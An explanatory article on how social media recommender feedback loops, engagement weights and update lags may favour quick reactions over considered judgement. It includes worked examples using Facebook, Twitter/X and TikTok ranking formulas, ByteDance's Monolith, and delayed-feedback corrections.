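# Recommender feedback loops and the advantage they give to quick reactions over considered judgement

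## How a feed turns reactions into what people see

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user of a website or app sees. On social media, it produces the feed, the scrolling list of posts or videos people see when they open Facebook, TikTok, YouTube or X (formerly Twitter). The software learns from signals, which are the user actions a platform records, such as likes, replies, shares and seconds of viewing. These actions affect what the feed shows next, which in turn affects what people do, creating a feedback loop. Many critics suspect that this loop favours quick reactions, which people make within seconds and with little thought, over considered judgement, which they reach after thinking about a post.

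In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes three ways a post can spread. In a subscription model, it reaches the people who follow its author. In a network model, those followers can also reshare it to their own followers, which is how posts go viral. In an algorithmic model, the platform shows each user the posts they seem most likely to act on, no matter who wrote them. Real platforms mix the three, though Twitter ran almost purely on the network model until it introduced a ranked feed in 2016, and TikTok's For You page is close to the algorithmic model.

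A chronological feed, the older arrangement, shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without predicting engagement. Researchers often use it as the baseline for judging a ranked feed, but it is less neutral than it sounds, because people still reshare on impulse and accounts with large audiences still grow more easily. Platforms mostly abandoned it because of the volume of posts. Instagram has reported that by 2016 its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds.

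### One post's way through the pipeline

Suppose a city closes a busy street to cars and two people post about it. One writes, "Whoever voted for this has never had a job." The other writes nine paragraphs comparing traffic counts and shop takings before and after a trial closure. Ana, who lives nearby, opens the app. She follows the second author and has never heard of the first.

The platform hosts too many posts to assess each one while Ana waits, so a fast, rough search first narrows them to a few hundred candidates. X (2026) describes two sources of candidates in the notes to the For You feed code it released in May. One supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, including the traffic post. The other searches the rest of the platform for posts that resemble the user's past activity, and it finds the one-liner because Ana has argued about parking before. Filters then remove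 posts that are too old, that she has already seen, or that come from people she has blocked.

Next, a model predicts what Ana would do with each candidate. X's model estimates the probability of each of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, blocking the author and reporting the post. Narayanan explains that such predictions are based on how people similar to Ana behaved when they saw similar posts. X reports that it has removed all hand-written rules about a post's features, and that the model learns which features matter from users' histories. If people like Ana reply to one-liners, the model will learn that pattern without anyone at the company having to decide that one-liners deserve an audience.

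The system then combines the predictions into a single score. Each action carries a weight, and the score is a weighted sum:

score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × probability that the user takes it)

The weights can change which post ranks higher even when users' reactions stay the same. Suppose that out of 10,000 users similar to Ana, 40 would like the one-liner and 20 would reply to it, while 50 would like the traffic post and 4 would reply. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, the one-liner scores 240 and the traffic post 90. If a reply counts half as much as a like, the one-liner scores 50 and the traffic post 52, so the traffic post ranks higher. X's notes from May give the formula but not the values of the weights. The company added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка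 в 40 раз*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab.

Finally, the system sorts the candidates by score and assembles the feed, making adjustments such as spacing out posts by the same author and inserting advertisements. Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy, in a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, found that Facebook, Reddit, TikTok, X and YouTube all follow this sequence of selecting, ranking and assembling. The platforms differ in the inputs they give the system and in what they set it to maximise.

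Ana sees the one-liner at the top and fires off an angry reply in four seconds. Further down she opens the traffic post, reads half of it, and puts the phone away to think about it on the bus. The platform records a reply to the one-liner and a partial read of the other. Both records become training data, the examples from which the model learns to make its next predictions. Kristina Lerman, a researcher at Indiana University, draws the whole cycle as a loop in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026). With "model" in place of her "algorithm", it runs:

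**behaviour → data → model → exposure → behaviour**

Exposure here means which posts reach which people. The lag is the time between a reaction and the change in exposure it causes. A single feed can have several lags because a reaction can change exposure in more than one way. One way is through retraining the model. A faster way is through Ana's own history. X's system fetches her recent actions each time it builds her feed, so this morning's reply can influence what she sees this afternoon even if the model has not changed. The third way is through data about the post. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, examined the code Twitter published in 2023 and noted that live data on a tweet come to dominate the predictions about it as they build up. What happens in a tweet's first few minutes therefore does much to determine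 who sees it later.

### Why platforms learn from actions

Narayanan defines engagement as any score that depends only on what the user does from moment to moment. Engagement-based ranking orders posts by how likely the user is to act on them. Most people who run platforms ultimately want revenue and users who are content enough to come back. But no one can measure how showing a user one post rather than another affects whether she still uses the app next year. The platform can see at once whether she replied, so it uses engagement as a proxy for those longer-term goals.

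Using reactions to choose what people see assumes that what users do shows what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. The alternative is to use stated preference, which is what users say they want to see when asked. Some platforms run surveys, but Edelson and colleagues knew of none that asks after every post. One reason is that recording reactions produces far more data than asking questions. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves a record of more than half a million reactions without answering a single question. In 2016, YouTube's engineers said they trained on what people watched rather than on thumbs-up ratings or survey answers because they had orders of magnitude more viewing data.

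Some revealed preferences are less hasty than others, since finishing a long post takes more commitment than tapping a heart. In October 2026 Elon Musk, who owns X, described models in development that would better predict how long people view a post and whether they read it to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) pointed out that X has not explained how much these predictions would count beside the existing signals. Reading time is still behaviour, though, and people can finish a post and then regret reading it.

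### Fast and slow thinking

Psychologists often distinguish System 1 thinking, which is fast, automatic and emotional, from System 2 thinking, which is slow, deliberate and effortful. Researchers dispute how cleanly the mind divides this way, but the distinction is useful for understanding feeds because a single tap can reflect either a quick reaction or a considered judgement.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest eats nearly all of them without quite noticing, and the host has to decide whether to refill the bowl. The guest may love chips, or may keep eating only because the bowl is within reach, and might be grateful if the host moved it to another room. In the second case, the guest keeps eating on impulse (System 1) despite having meant, on reflection, to stop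 some time ago (System 2). A host who looks only at how much the guest eats cannot tell the two cases apart, and may make things worse by refilling the bowl out of kindness.

They then mathematically model a user scrolling through a feed in which some items appeal to System 1. After each of those items, the user moves on to the next one automatically. System 2 decides whether to stay only when an item lacks that appeal. If half of all items appeal to System 1, a user who wants to leave sits through one more item on average, and if nine in ten do, the average is nine. The platform records longer sessions in the second case. If it assumes revealed preference, it concludes that its users are happier, even though the extra items gave them nothing and took up their time.

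The platform in this model has no interest in profit and is trying to please its users, so the error comes entirely from how it interprets their behaviour. Advertising may well make the problem worse, but the problem can arise without it. Longer sessions are not always bad, since some content leaves people who consume more of it better off by their own standards. The model shows that engagement can rise while users' benefit falls, but not how often that happens on real platforms.

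Lerman argues that feeds systematically favour System 1. Fast responses arrive sooner than slow ones, there are more of them, and they vary less from person to person, which makes them easier to predict. A model judged on how well it predicts behaviour will therefore succeed mostly by predicting reactive behaviour. She expects this bias to be strongest when people face more information than they can handle, since they then fall back on mental shortcuts. Her account is plausible, but the paper is a theoretical framework that draws on other people's findings and does not measure the size of the bias on any platform.

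### What counts as a hot take

A hot take is a post that states a strong opinion with little reasoning and draws quick reactions. The one-liner about the closed street is a clear case. A hot take need not be false, angry or extreme, though people tend to confuse these qualities with it. "This is the best album of the decade" is a hot take, but it is cheerful and moderate, and a fact-checker couldn't settle whether it is true. Writing can also have any of these qualities without being a hot take. A calm essay with forty references can make a false claim about a vaccine, someone furious about the street closure can argue carefully against it, and a philosopher can defend an extreme conclusion over thirty pages that nobody reacts to in seconds.

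The distinction matters because researchers seldom measure hot takes, and instead measure things that are easier to label. For instance, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) looked at whether posts were angry, partisan or hostile to the out-group, meaning people on the other side of a social or political divide from the user. Hot takes probably overlap a good deal with such posts, but a finding about angry posts applies only to hot takes that are also angry, which excludes the album post.

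### Speed and haste

The suspicion that feeds favour quick reactions contains two separate claims, and it is possible for either to be true without the other.

A feed that re-ranks posts soon after people react may favour posts whose reactions come early. Suppose that 100 people see each of the two posts about the street at noon, and that ten of each hundred will end up approving, sincerely and after as much thought as they need. The one-liner's ten approve within seconds, while the other post's ten need ten minutes to read it. A feed that re-ranks at 12:05 has ten approvals for the one-liner and none for the longer post, so it shows the one-liner to more people unless its model has learned to expect late reactions to long posts. A feed that waited until one o'clock would have counted ten approvals for each. By then, the feed that re-ranked early may have shown the one-liner to thousands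 more people, whose reactions add to its lead. If a platform also drops posts once they reach a certain age, a slow reader's approval may arrive too late to affect who sees the post.

There is good evidence that early leads can grow in this way. Lerman cites the 2006 MusicLab experiment, in which participants chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, but which songs these were varied widely between groups under identical conditions. A song's quality, as measured in a group without the ranking, was a poor predictor of its success. The experiment shows a loop magnifying early differences, but it did not compare songs that people liked at once with songs they came to like over time, so it does not show whether quick reactions in particular benefit.

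The other claim is that people's quick reactions may not reflect what they want, however long a feed waits to use them. Narayanan gives the example of a user who swipes past a doctor recommending a flu shot because the doctor doesn't look like the stereotype of one, and lingers on an angry video that the user later regrets watching. A feed that retrains on those two reactions will learn the same wrong preferences whether it does so every minute or once a month.

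A feed could update too quickly without relying on hasty reactions, or rely on hasty reactions without updating too quickly. If it updated within seconds but used only answers to a question such as "Was this worth your time?", its loop would be fast but its signals fairly considered. A feed that updated monthly from taps and swipes would have a slow loop and hasty signals. Waiting longer before acting on reactions might help with speed but would do little about haste, and better signals could leave the competition for early reactions unchanged. The difference also affects what outsiders can establish by auditing what a recommender system shows and to whom. Most audits compare the posts a feed ranks highly with the posts its users say they want, or with a chronological feed. This can show that the ranking departs from people's considered judgement, but not how much of the gap a slower loop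 would close, because the delay between reactions and updates is the same throughout.

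## Finding out which reactions count and how quickly they act

To map a feed's loop, an analyst needs to know what the platform records for each signal, how much the signal counts in the score, and how long it takes to change what people see. Platforms rarely publish all three. Most of what outsiders know about weights comes from documents leaked from Facebook and TikTok, and from code released by Twitter, later X. The fullest account of lag comes from engineers at ByteDance, which created TikTok.

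### Facebook's points for interaction

By the start of 2018, Facebook already ranked posts by how many people reacted to them, commented on them or shared them. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), who ran the News Feed, announced that Facebook would also favour posts that start conversations, especially between friends and family. He said Facebook would predict which posts each user might want to interact with, but gave no numbers.

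Hagey and Horwitz (2021), using internal documents, reported in *The Wall Street Journal* how many points Facebook gave each type of reaction. Under the formula, which Facebook called "meaningful social interactions", a like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment thirty. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people interacting were friends, strangers or members of the same group. An angry face counted as much as a heart until Facebook cut the angry face's weight.

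Facebook had chosen these values in a hurry. Staff put together the first version of the formula in just over a month, according to an internal note from December 2017 described in a CNN story carried by KEYT, a Californian television station. The question in the note was how research could settle "what weight should go on a like vs a comment" in that time. Facebook drew on a survey of its users. A spokeswoman told CNN that the company had done significant research on the formula and tested various versions before launch.

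The survey added users' stated preferences to the formula, but only at the outset and only for whole kinds of action. Even if users value comments more than likes on average, the formula gives a comment insulting a friend as many points as one consoling that friend, and nobody asks users about either one. Weighting comments heavily doesn't necessarily reward thought. Typing takes more effort than tapping, but Ana typed her angry reply in four seconds. By the autumn of 2018, the head of BuzzFeed was complaining to Facebook that the new formula gave publishers a reason to produce divisive posts.

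### A worked example with Twitter's weights

In 2023 Twitter published its ranking formula, a weighted sum of the kind described earlier. It soon replaced the weights in its public files with revised ones, so two versions are in circulation. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reported that in the earlier version a reply was worth 27 reposts (then called retweets), and a reply that the post's author answered was worth 75. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the revised values, which include 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. Some confusion arises because a reply was worth 27 reposts in the earlier version and 27 likes in the revised one.

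This example applies the revised weights to two posts. A user is twice as likely to like or repost Post B as Post A, but six times as likely to reply to Post A as Post B.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like (weight 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Probability of a repost (weight 1) | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Probability of a reply (weight 13.5) | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| Score | 0.025 + 0.01 + 0.405 = 0.44 | 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.0675 ≈ 0.14 |

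Post A scores three times as high as the other post with half the likes, and more than nine-tenths of its score comes from replies. Under the earlier weights, Post A would have scored 0.845 and the other post 0.205, so halving the value of a reply narrowed the gap without changing the order. Post A stays ahead as long as a reply counts for more than 1.4 reposts. Anyone redesigning a feed can do this calculation to check whether a lower weight will help before announcing it.

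A large negative weight can reverse the ranking even when the reaction is rare. *X just open sourced its algorithm*, a newsletter post about the 2026 code, puts the old system's weight for a report at roughly −369. If one in a thousand similar users would report Post A, its score falls from 0.44 to 0.07, and Post B ranks higher.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* observed that Twitter did not seem to predict passive actions, such as pausing on a tweet while scrolling, and welcomed the omission. It argued that a feed that optimises for pauses will spread posts that people can't help staring at but would never choose to share.

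TikTok does count passive behaviour. In December 2021 Ben Smith of *The New York Times* published a simplified formula from an internal TikTok document:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

P is a predicted probability, E(playtime) is how long the system expects the user to watch, and each V is the value TikTok puts on that action. The leak revealed the signals but not their weights. Two of the four terms are about watching, so TikTok can learn from someone who never taps a button.

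### What X disclosed in 2026

X's current ranker, Phoenix, is based on Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to nisalrenuja's online walkthrough of the code (2026), xAI first published it on 20 January 2026 and followed with a major update on 15 May. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers complained that the January code would not help anyone trying to understand how X works. Their complaint was reasonable, because neither release included the values of the weights, and the order of Post A and Post B depends on them.

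The August release supplied those values. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, quoting a TechCrunch report, described a codebase 10 to 15 times larger than before, with the parameters that weight each signal. Foreground Digital (2026), in *X published the real rules of reach*, copied out the full list, of which these are the main entries:

| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 |
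|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying | 5 |
| Quoting the post, or sending it in a private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking | 0.4 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

A reply now counts as much as ten likes, down from 27 in Twitter's revised formula. Post A would still score higher than Post B, 0.185 to 0.095. But if five in every thousand similar users would also copy Post B's link, its score would rise by 0.1 to 0.195, putting it ahead. When two people follow each other, X still adds 15 points to the reply weight on their original posts, bringing it to 20.

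According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the code made with the help of AI, these weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will act, and the formula never subtracts a fixed amount for each report a post has received. People quickly misread the numbers. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, relayed *Business Insider*'s finding that a copied link is worth 40 times as much as a like, and others wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. According to a comment in the code, the weights reflect how often people take an action as well as how much X values it; rare actions need large weights to affect the score at all.

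A reaction's weight therefore means little without its typical probability. Suppose one user in 50 likes a post and one in 5,000 copies its link. Likes then add 0.01 to the post's score and copied links add 0.004, although a copied link has 40 times the weight. Even a large contribution leaves the order unchanged if it is the same for every post. The signals whose weighted predictions differ most between competing posts decide the ranking.

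The same reasoning applies to the smallest weight in the table, 0.004 for each second of viewing time. A prediction of one minute's viewing would add 0.24 to a post's score, while a 3% chance of a reply would add 0.15. On those figures, a long post that people keep reading could outrank a one-line post that provokes replies. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns against reading the arithmetic too literally, since the system may rescale its predictions before weighting them. Still, X has moved away from the restraint that the Knight Institute praised in 2023, and now learns from people who view posts without responding to them.

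After adding up the predictions, X adjusts the total. It multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the author, and does the same to replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. It also lowers the scores of an author's second and later posts in the same batch. In Ana's feed, the stranger's one-liner would lose a quarter of its score and the traffic post would lose none.

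### Weights that keep moving

A list of these weights goes out of date within weeks. nisalrenuja found that X's engineers can change them without redeploying the software, and X has kept publishing new versions since August. Mick, a commentator who reads each release with the help of the AI model Claude, covers one from the start of December in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. By then the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for a click had fallen to 0.274, while the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72.

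Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, so a comparison over time should use ratios too. Mick describes the last change as increasing the penalty for "not interested", but measured in likes, the penalty fell from about 86 in August to 79 in December because the weight of a like rose faster.

The December release also contains rules about hasty or prompted replies. X now labels posts that fish for replies, and says that predicted replies no longer count towards their rank. Mick could not confirm that this rule was in force, because one switch is missing from the public code. Another label, "fast reply spam", applies when someone replies within seconds to a stranger's post that did not mention them, and it mutes the reply for 30 days. Ana's four-second reply to the one-liner could fall under that rule. Muting her reply would limit who sees it, but nothing in Mick's account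 suggests that it would stop the ranker from learning that she replied. The incentive to show her similar posts may remain, and 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes X as driving engagement by getting users to fight in the replies.

Even with the August release, outsiders cannot recalculate a real feed. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, lists the parts X held back, including the live model's trained parameters, the internal numbers that turn a user's history into predictions. Outsiders can put assumed probabilities into the formula, as in the example above, but they cannot find out the probability X gave to Ana's reply.

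### Three lags in one feed

A reply can affect recommendations through the user's recent history, the post's early popularity or the model, so every platform's feedback loop has at least three speeds.

X's Phoenix model combines a user's recent actions with a stored profile learned over a longer period. xAI's *X algorithm*, the notes that accompany the code, shows that X also looks up the topics a user follows and the posts it has already shown them. New actions can affect the next feed X builds, but the stored profile changes only when X updates the model.

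The one known delay, which can add up to three minutes to the lag, comes from X reusing posts it has already scored. X keeps up to 750 scored posts for 180 seconds after building a feed. If the user refreshes within that time and at least 500 are still available, X reuses them without scoring anything again. If Ana replies to the one-liner and refreshes a minute later, her new feed may not reflect her reply. The total lag is unknown because, according to *What's missing*, X has not published how it builds the history. An action might enter the history within a second or within an hour.

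An outsider could measure this lag directly with several new accounts that follow the same people. Half would reply to posts about parking while the rest did nothing, and the outsider would refresh all the feeds every few minutes. The lag is the time until the two groups' feeds differ from each other by more than the idle accounts' feeds differ among themselves. A handful of accounts will barely affect a model trained on millions of people, so the test isolates the history route.

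**Early popularity.** X's main formula doesn't include the number of likes a post has received, but a separate process for new posts does. In August, this process could lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to about fifteenth place in a feed. The code could choose that post by its likely rate of likes, but X had switched this option off. Mick reports that by December the process was open to authors with up to 50,000 followers, and early likes determined which new post got the place. The trial covers a post's first two hours or first 200 views.

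The 200-view limit matters more for the traffic post than the two-hour limit. Two hours is long enough to read nine paragraphs, but 200 people can scroll past a post in minutes, before most people who intend to read it have finished. The trial also counts likes, which take one tap, rather than the slower signals that X weights more heavily elsewhere.

ByteDance's engineers have published much more detail about this route than X has. They built a system called Monolith to shorten it.

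### How Monolith learns within minutes

Most recommender systems once learned in batches. The platform collected actions for hours or days, trained the model on them, and replaced the version that was serving users. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) argue in *Monolith* that this is too slow, because a person's interests can shift from one minute to the next. Their system keeps training while it serves users, a method they call online training.

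1. **It streams actions.** When a user clicks or likes something, the system writes the action to a queue at once. A second queue holds the features, meaning what the system knew about the user and the item when it showed the item.
2. **It joins each action to its features.** The two streams arrive in no reliable order, so each request carries a unique key that lets the system pair them. Some actions arrive very late, as when a shopper buys something days after seeing it. Monolith cannot hold every waiting set of features in memory, so it moves older ones to disk. When an action arrives, it searches the memory first and then the disk. Each matched pair becomes a training example.
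3. **It trains on the stream.** The system reads new examples as they arrive and updates a training copy of the model, while a separate serving copy goes on making recommendations.
4. **It synchronises the copies.** The model takes up several terabytes, too much to copy across every minute. Most of it consists of entries for individual users and items, and only a few of those change in any short period. Monolith keeps a list of the changed entries and sends those to the serving copy about once a minute. It updates the parts of the model that all users share less often, because they change more slowly.

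Because of the last step, the model itself has more than one lag. In a feed that ran on Monolith, the parameters specific to Ana and to the one-liner could change within a minute or so of her reply. The parameters that represent how people respond to posts in general would take longer to change.

Monolith's joining step keeps responses that arrive days late, so a reader's considered approval still reaches the model. But by then the model has learned from everyone who reacted immediately and has changed what it shows. In a system that trains once a day, by contrast, a reply after four seconds and a comment after ten minutes usually go into the same batch and take effect together.

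### What faster updates gained

Liu and colleagues tested whether the speed was worth having by running the system on records of people clicking on advertisements. They measured accuracy with AUC, the percentage chance that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50, and perfect ranking gives 100.

| How the model learned | AUC |
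|---|---|
| Batch training only | about 79.4 |
| Online training, synchronised every 5 hours | 79.66 |
| Online training, synchronised every hour | 79.78 |
| Online training, synchronised every 30 minutes | 79.80 |

Updating the model at all during the test brought most of the benefit. Shortening the synchronisation interval from five hours to one hour added 0.12 points, and shortening it again to 30 minutes added only 0.02, which means putting two more pairs of ads in the right order out of 10,000. ByteDance also compared online with batch training in a live test on ads, and online training again made better predictions. That test compared the two methods as a whole, so it does not show how much of the advantage came from synchronising every minute instead of every hour.

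In both tests, "better" means better at predicting clicks. A model would score a higher AUC if it learned within minutes which ads people click by mistake, or click and regret. The tests therefore cannot show whether faster updates gave anyone more of what they would choose on reflection.

They do show that, on this data, a platform could have synchronised hourly instead of half-hourly with almost no loss of accuracy. Two things limit how far this finding applies to a social feed. Advertisers can run the same ad for weeks, while a post may matter for only an afternoon, so an hour's delay could harm a feed more. The paper also describes Monolith as part of BytePlus Recommend, a product that ByteDance sells to other companies, and does not state how often TikTok's own feed updates its model.

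## Working out when a fast loop favours quick reactions

The most useful theory here comes from two small models, which can help narrow down when a feed favours quick reactions. Knowing the feed's weights and lags is not enough to tell. The first model describes a person who keeps scrolling after she has had enough, and the second describes two posts whose readers respond at different speeds.

### How longer sessions can be worth less

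In the scrolling model of Kleinberg and colleagues, System 1 can carry the user on to the next item after System 2 has had enough. System 2 also looks ahead, though, and decides whether to open the app at all, taking into account that System 1 will be in charge for part of the visit. Four quantities govern what happens:

- moreishness (p), the chance that an item appeals to System 1;
- span (q), the chance after each item that System 2 still wants more;
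- value (v), what an item is worth to System 2, on average, while it still wants more;
- the outside option (W), what the user could have got from doing something else for the length of one item.

A visit has two phases. While System 2 still wants more, the user views 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Then she has had enough, but System 1 keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average. Those items give her nothing, and each costs her W. Adding the phases together gives:

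average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Moreishness lengthens the session and lowers its value. If the net value would fall below zero, System 2 keeps the user off the app altogether. Here are some invented numbers, with a value of 3, an outside option of 1 and a span of one half:

| Moreishness | Items per session | Net value to the user |
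|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

An analyst tracking session length would see it triple before the user stopped visiting. The pattern doesn't depend on these numbers. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, engagement peaks exactly where the visit is worth nothing to the user.

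A six-item session can also come from a feed that serves the user well. If nothing in the feed were moreish and the span were five in six, the same user would view six items on average and gain a net value of 12. The platform cannot tell from session length alone which of these feeds it is running.

Engagement and value can differ even for someone with perfect self-control. They may watch a series of long instructional videos to the end when one short video would have taught them the same thing. Kleinberg and colleagues show that in their model, when the most engaging content differs from the most valuable, it is either more moreish or has a longer span and less value per item. Engagement is therefore a nearly perfect guide to value when little of the content is moreish and all of it is worth about the same. A narrow service, such as an app for language lessons, might come close to meeting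 these conditions, but a feed that mixes family news, jokes and war reporting probably doesn't.

A platform can serve its users better by keeping some moreishness than by driving it to zero, because content that appeals to System 1 is often more enjoyable for System 2 as well. Suppose that in the example above, value rises steadily from 3 towards 5 as moreishness goes from 0 to 1. The user is then best off at a moreishness of one half, where her visit is worth 5 instead of 4. Past that point, her sessions keep getting longer but are worth less to her.

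A platform can look for clues about which side of the peak it is on. It can ask people to rate their sessions and check whether they rate longer ones higher. If ratings rise with session length and then fall, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. The platform can count visitors as well as minutes, since longer sessions among fewer people are a bad sign. Some researchers have built recommenders that learn from return visits for a similar reason. The platform can also suggest a break and see how many people leave immediately.

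The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that items come at random from an unchanging mix and that the user knows roughly what a visit will be worth to her. It also contains no lag, so it supports the worry that recommenders favour quick reactions but can't show whether the speed of the loop matters.

### Why easy predictions can crowd out good ones

Lerman extends the concern about one person's impulses to what a ranking system learns. She starts from the premise that quick reactions are more frequent and more uniform than considered ones, and so easier to predict. She claims that information overload strengthens this pattern, relying partly on a 2017 study she co-authored on how people judge answers on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

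If Lerman is right, some obvious remedies fail. Collecting more behaviour doesn't help, because the extra records have the same bias. Predicting behaviour more accurately doesn't help either, because even a perfect model would predict only what people will tap. Publishing the algorithm doesn't change its goal, and people who understand why a post tempts them can still give in to it. She concludes that some harms call for limits on the loop itself.

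The argument has a gap, though, because a reaction that is easy to predict doesn't necessarily put a post at the top. If a ranker predicts with certainty that Ana will scroll past a one-liner about cricket, it will rank that post low.

Competition between posts for places in a feed could give quick reactions an advantage. Suppose that 300 one-liners and 300 long posts are candidates for Ana's feed, and that she would approve of 30 of each. People respond to one-liners in much the same way, so the model can use other users' reactions to predict which ones she will like, and it gives those a 60% probability of approval. Her considered judgements of long posts differ more from other people's, and the platform has few records of them, so the model gives every long post a probability close to the average, 10%. The top 30 places all go to one-liners, although she would have approved of just as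 many long posts.

On this account, quick reactions have an advantage because the model lacks information about considered judgement. The advantage shrinks if the platform finds signals that reveal more about what Ana thinks on reflection, and it disappears if her responses to long posts turn out to be as predictable as her responses to short ones. Its size on a real feed can't be derived from the theory and has to be measured.

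### Two posts against the clock

Modelling the effect of speed takes a different model, which makes no psychological assumptions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone sees two posts at noon. A hot take gets approval from 10% of viewers after a mean delay of 1 minute, and a reasoned post gets approval from 20% after a mean delay of 60 minutes. All the approvals are equally sincere.

Assume that the delays follow an exponential distribution, in which responses come thickest at the start and then tail off. The share of viewers who have approved by time t is:

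eventual share × (1 − e^(−t / mean delay))

| Time since viewing | Hot take | Reasoned post | Fraction of the reasoned post's approvals received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6.3% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| 10 minutes | 10.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
| 42 minutes | 10.0% | 10.1% | 50.3% |
| 1 hour | 10.0% | 12.6% | 63.2% |
| 4 hours | 10.0% | 19.6% | 98.2% |

A feed that counted approvals after ten minutes would rate the hot take more than three times as highly as the reasoned post. If it counted after four hours, it would rate the hot take about half as highly as the reasoned post. The order flips at about 42 minutes, when half of the reasoned post's approvals have arrived. If the reasoned post were only slightly better, with an eventual approval rate of 11%, the hot take would stay ahead for 2 hours and 24 minutes.

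The feed can keep its ten-minute lag and still rank the reasoned post first if its designers know how quickly each kind of post collects reactions. After ten minutes, 15.4% of the reasoned post's approvals should have arrived, so dividing 3.1% by 15.4% recovers the true figure of 20%. Nearly all of the hot take's approvals have arrived by then, so its figure stays at 10%.

A short lag therefore does harm only when the platform does not correct for late reactions or never records them. Keeping late reactions, as ByteDance's Monolith does, does not correct for their absence, because the ranking still leaves them out until they arrive.

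Reactions that are never recorded are a harder problem than late ones. Ana put her phone away to think about the traffic post. If she decides that it was right but never goes back to say so, the platform won't record her approval however long it waits. Suppose that half of the people who come to approve of the reasoned post do the same. Its recorded approval then levels off at 10%, and dividing an early count by the fraction of reactions expected by that time gives an estimate of 10%, when the true figure is 20%.

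Small audiences also limit the correction, because dividing by a small fraction magnifies the effect of chance. If 100 people see the reasoned post, about three should have approved of it after ten minutes. But about 18% of the time, no more than one will have, and the corrected estimate will then fall below the hot take's 10%. With 1,000 viewers this would almost never happen. For a post by someone with few followers, the feed may have to either wait or show the post to more people before using the estimate.

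### What advertisers do about late answers

Advertising companies have worked on this problem for more than a decade, because people often buy long after they click on an ad. Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) deals with purchases made up to a month after the click. A company that assumes that everyone who hasn't bought yet never will underrates its newest ads, just as a recommender that relies on the ten-minute count underrates the reasoned post.

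Chapelle's solution trains two models together. One estimates how likely a person is to ever respond, and the other estimates how long a response takes. Someone who hasn't responded may never do so or may just need more time, and the models together give the probability of each, based on how much time has passed. In the invented example, someone who hasn't approved the hot take after ten minutes almost certainly never will, but the chance that they will still approve the reasoned post is 17.5%, only slightly below the 20% at the start.

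Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, works out how much a learner can gain from silence of this kind. The gain can be negative when one answer is much more common than the other, because the answers that arrive in time are then unrepresentative of the rest. Gaikwad also shows that, when the period for collecting data is fixed, waiting a moderate time before labelling each example can work better than labelling it immediately. Some of these guarantees assume that the meaning of silence is already known for each kind of example. A real platform would have to estimate it, and Gaikwad leaves open how well it could.

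Twitter tried simpler corrections on its video ads. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that recorded every ad as unclicked as soon as it appeared, then added a second record if the user clicked. If 20 out of 100 viewers click, the system has 120 records, 20 of them clicks, and the click rate appears to be 16.7%. Dividing the share of clicks by the share of non-clicks gives the correct 20%. In a week-long live test, this correction and a closely related one each raised revenue per thousand ad requests by about 55% over the uncorrected version.

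Yet this method would not help the reasoned post. After ten minutes the system would hold 100 non-approvals and about three approvals, and the same division gives 3%. The method corrects the double counting once reactions have arrived, but makes no allowance for reactions that are still to come. A platform that "corrects for delayed feedback" may be solving only one of these problems, so it helps to ask which.

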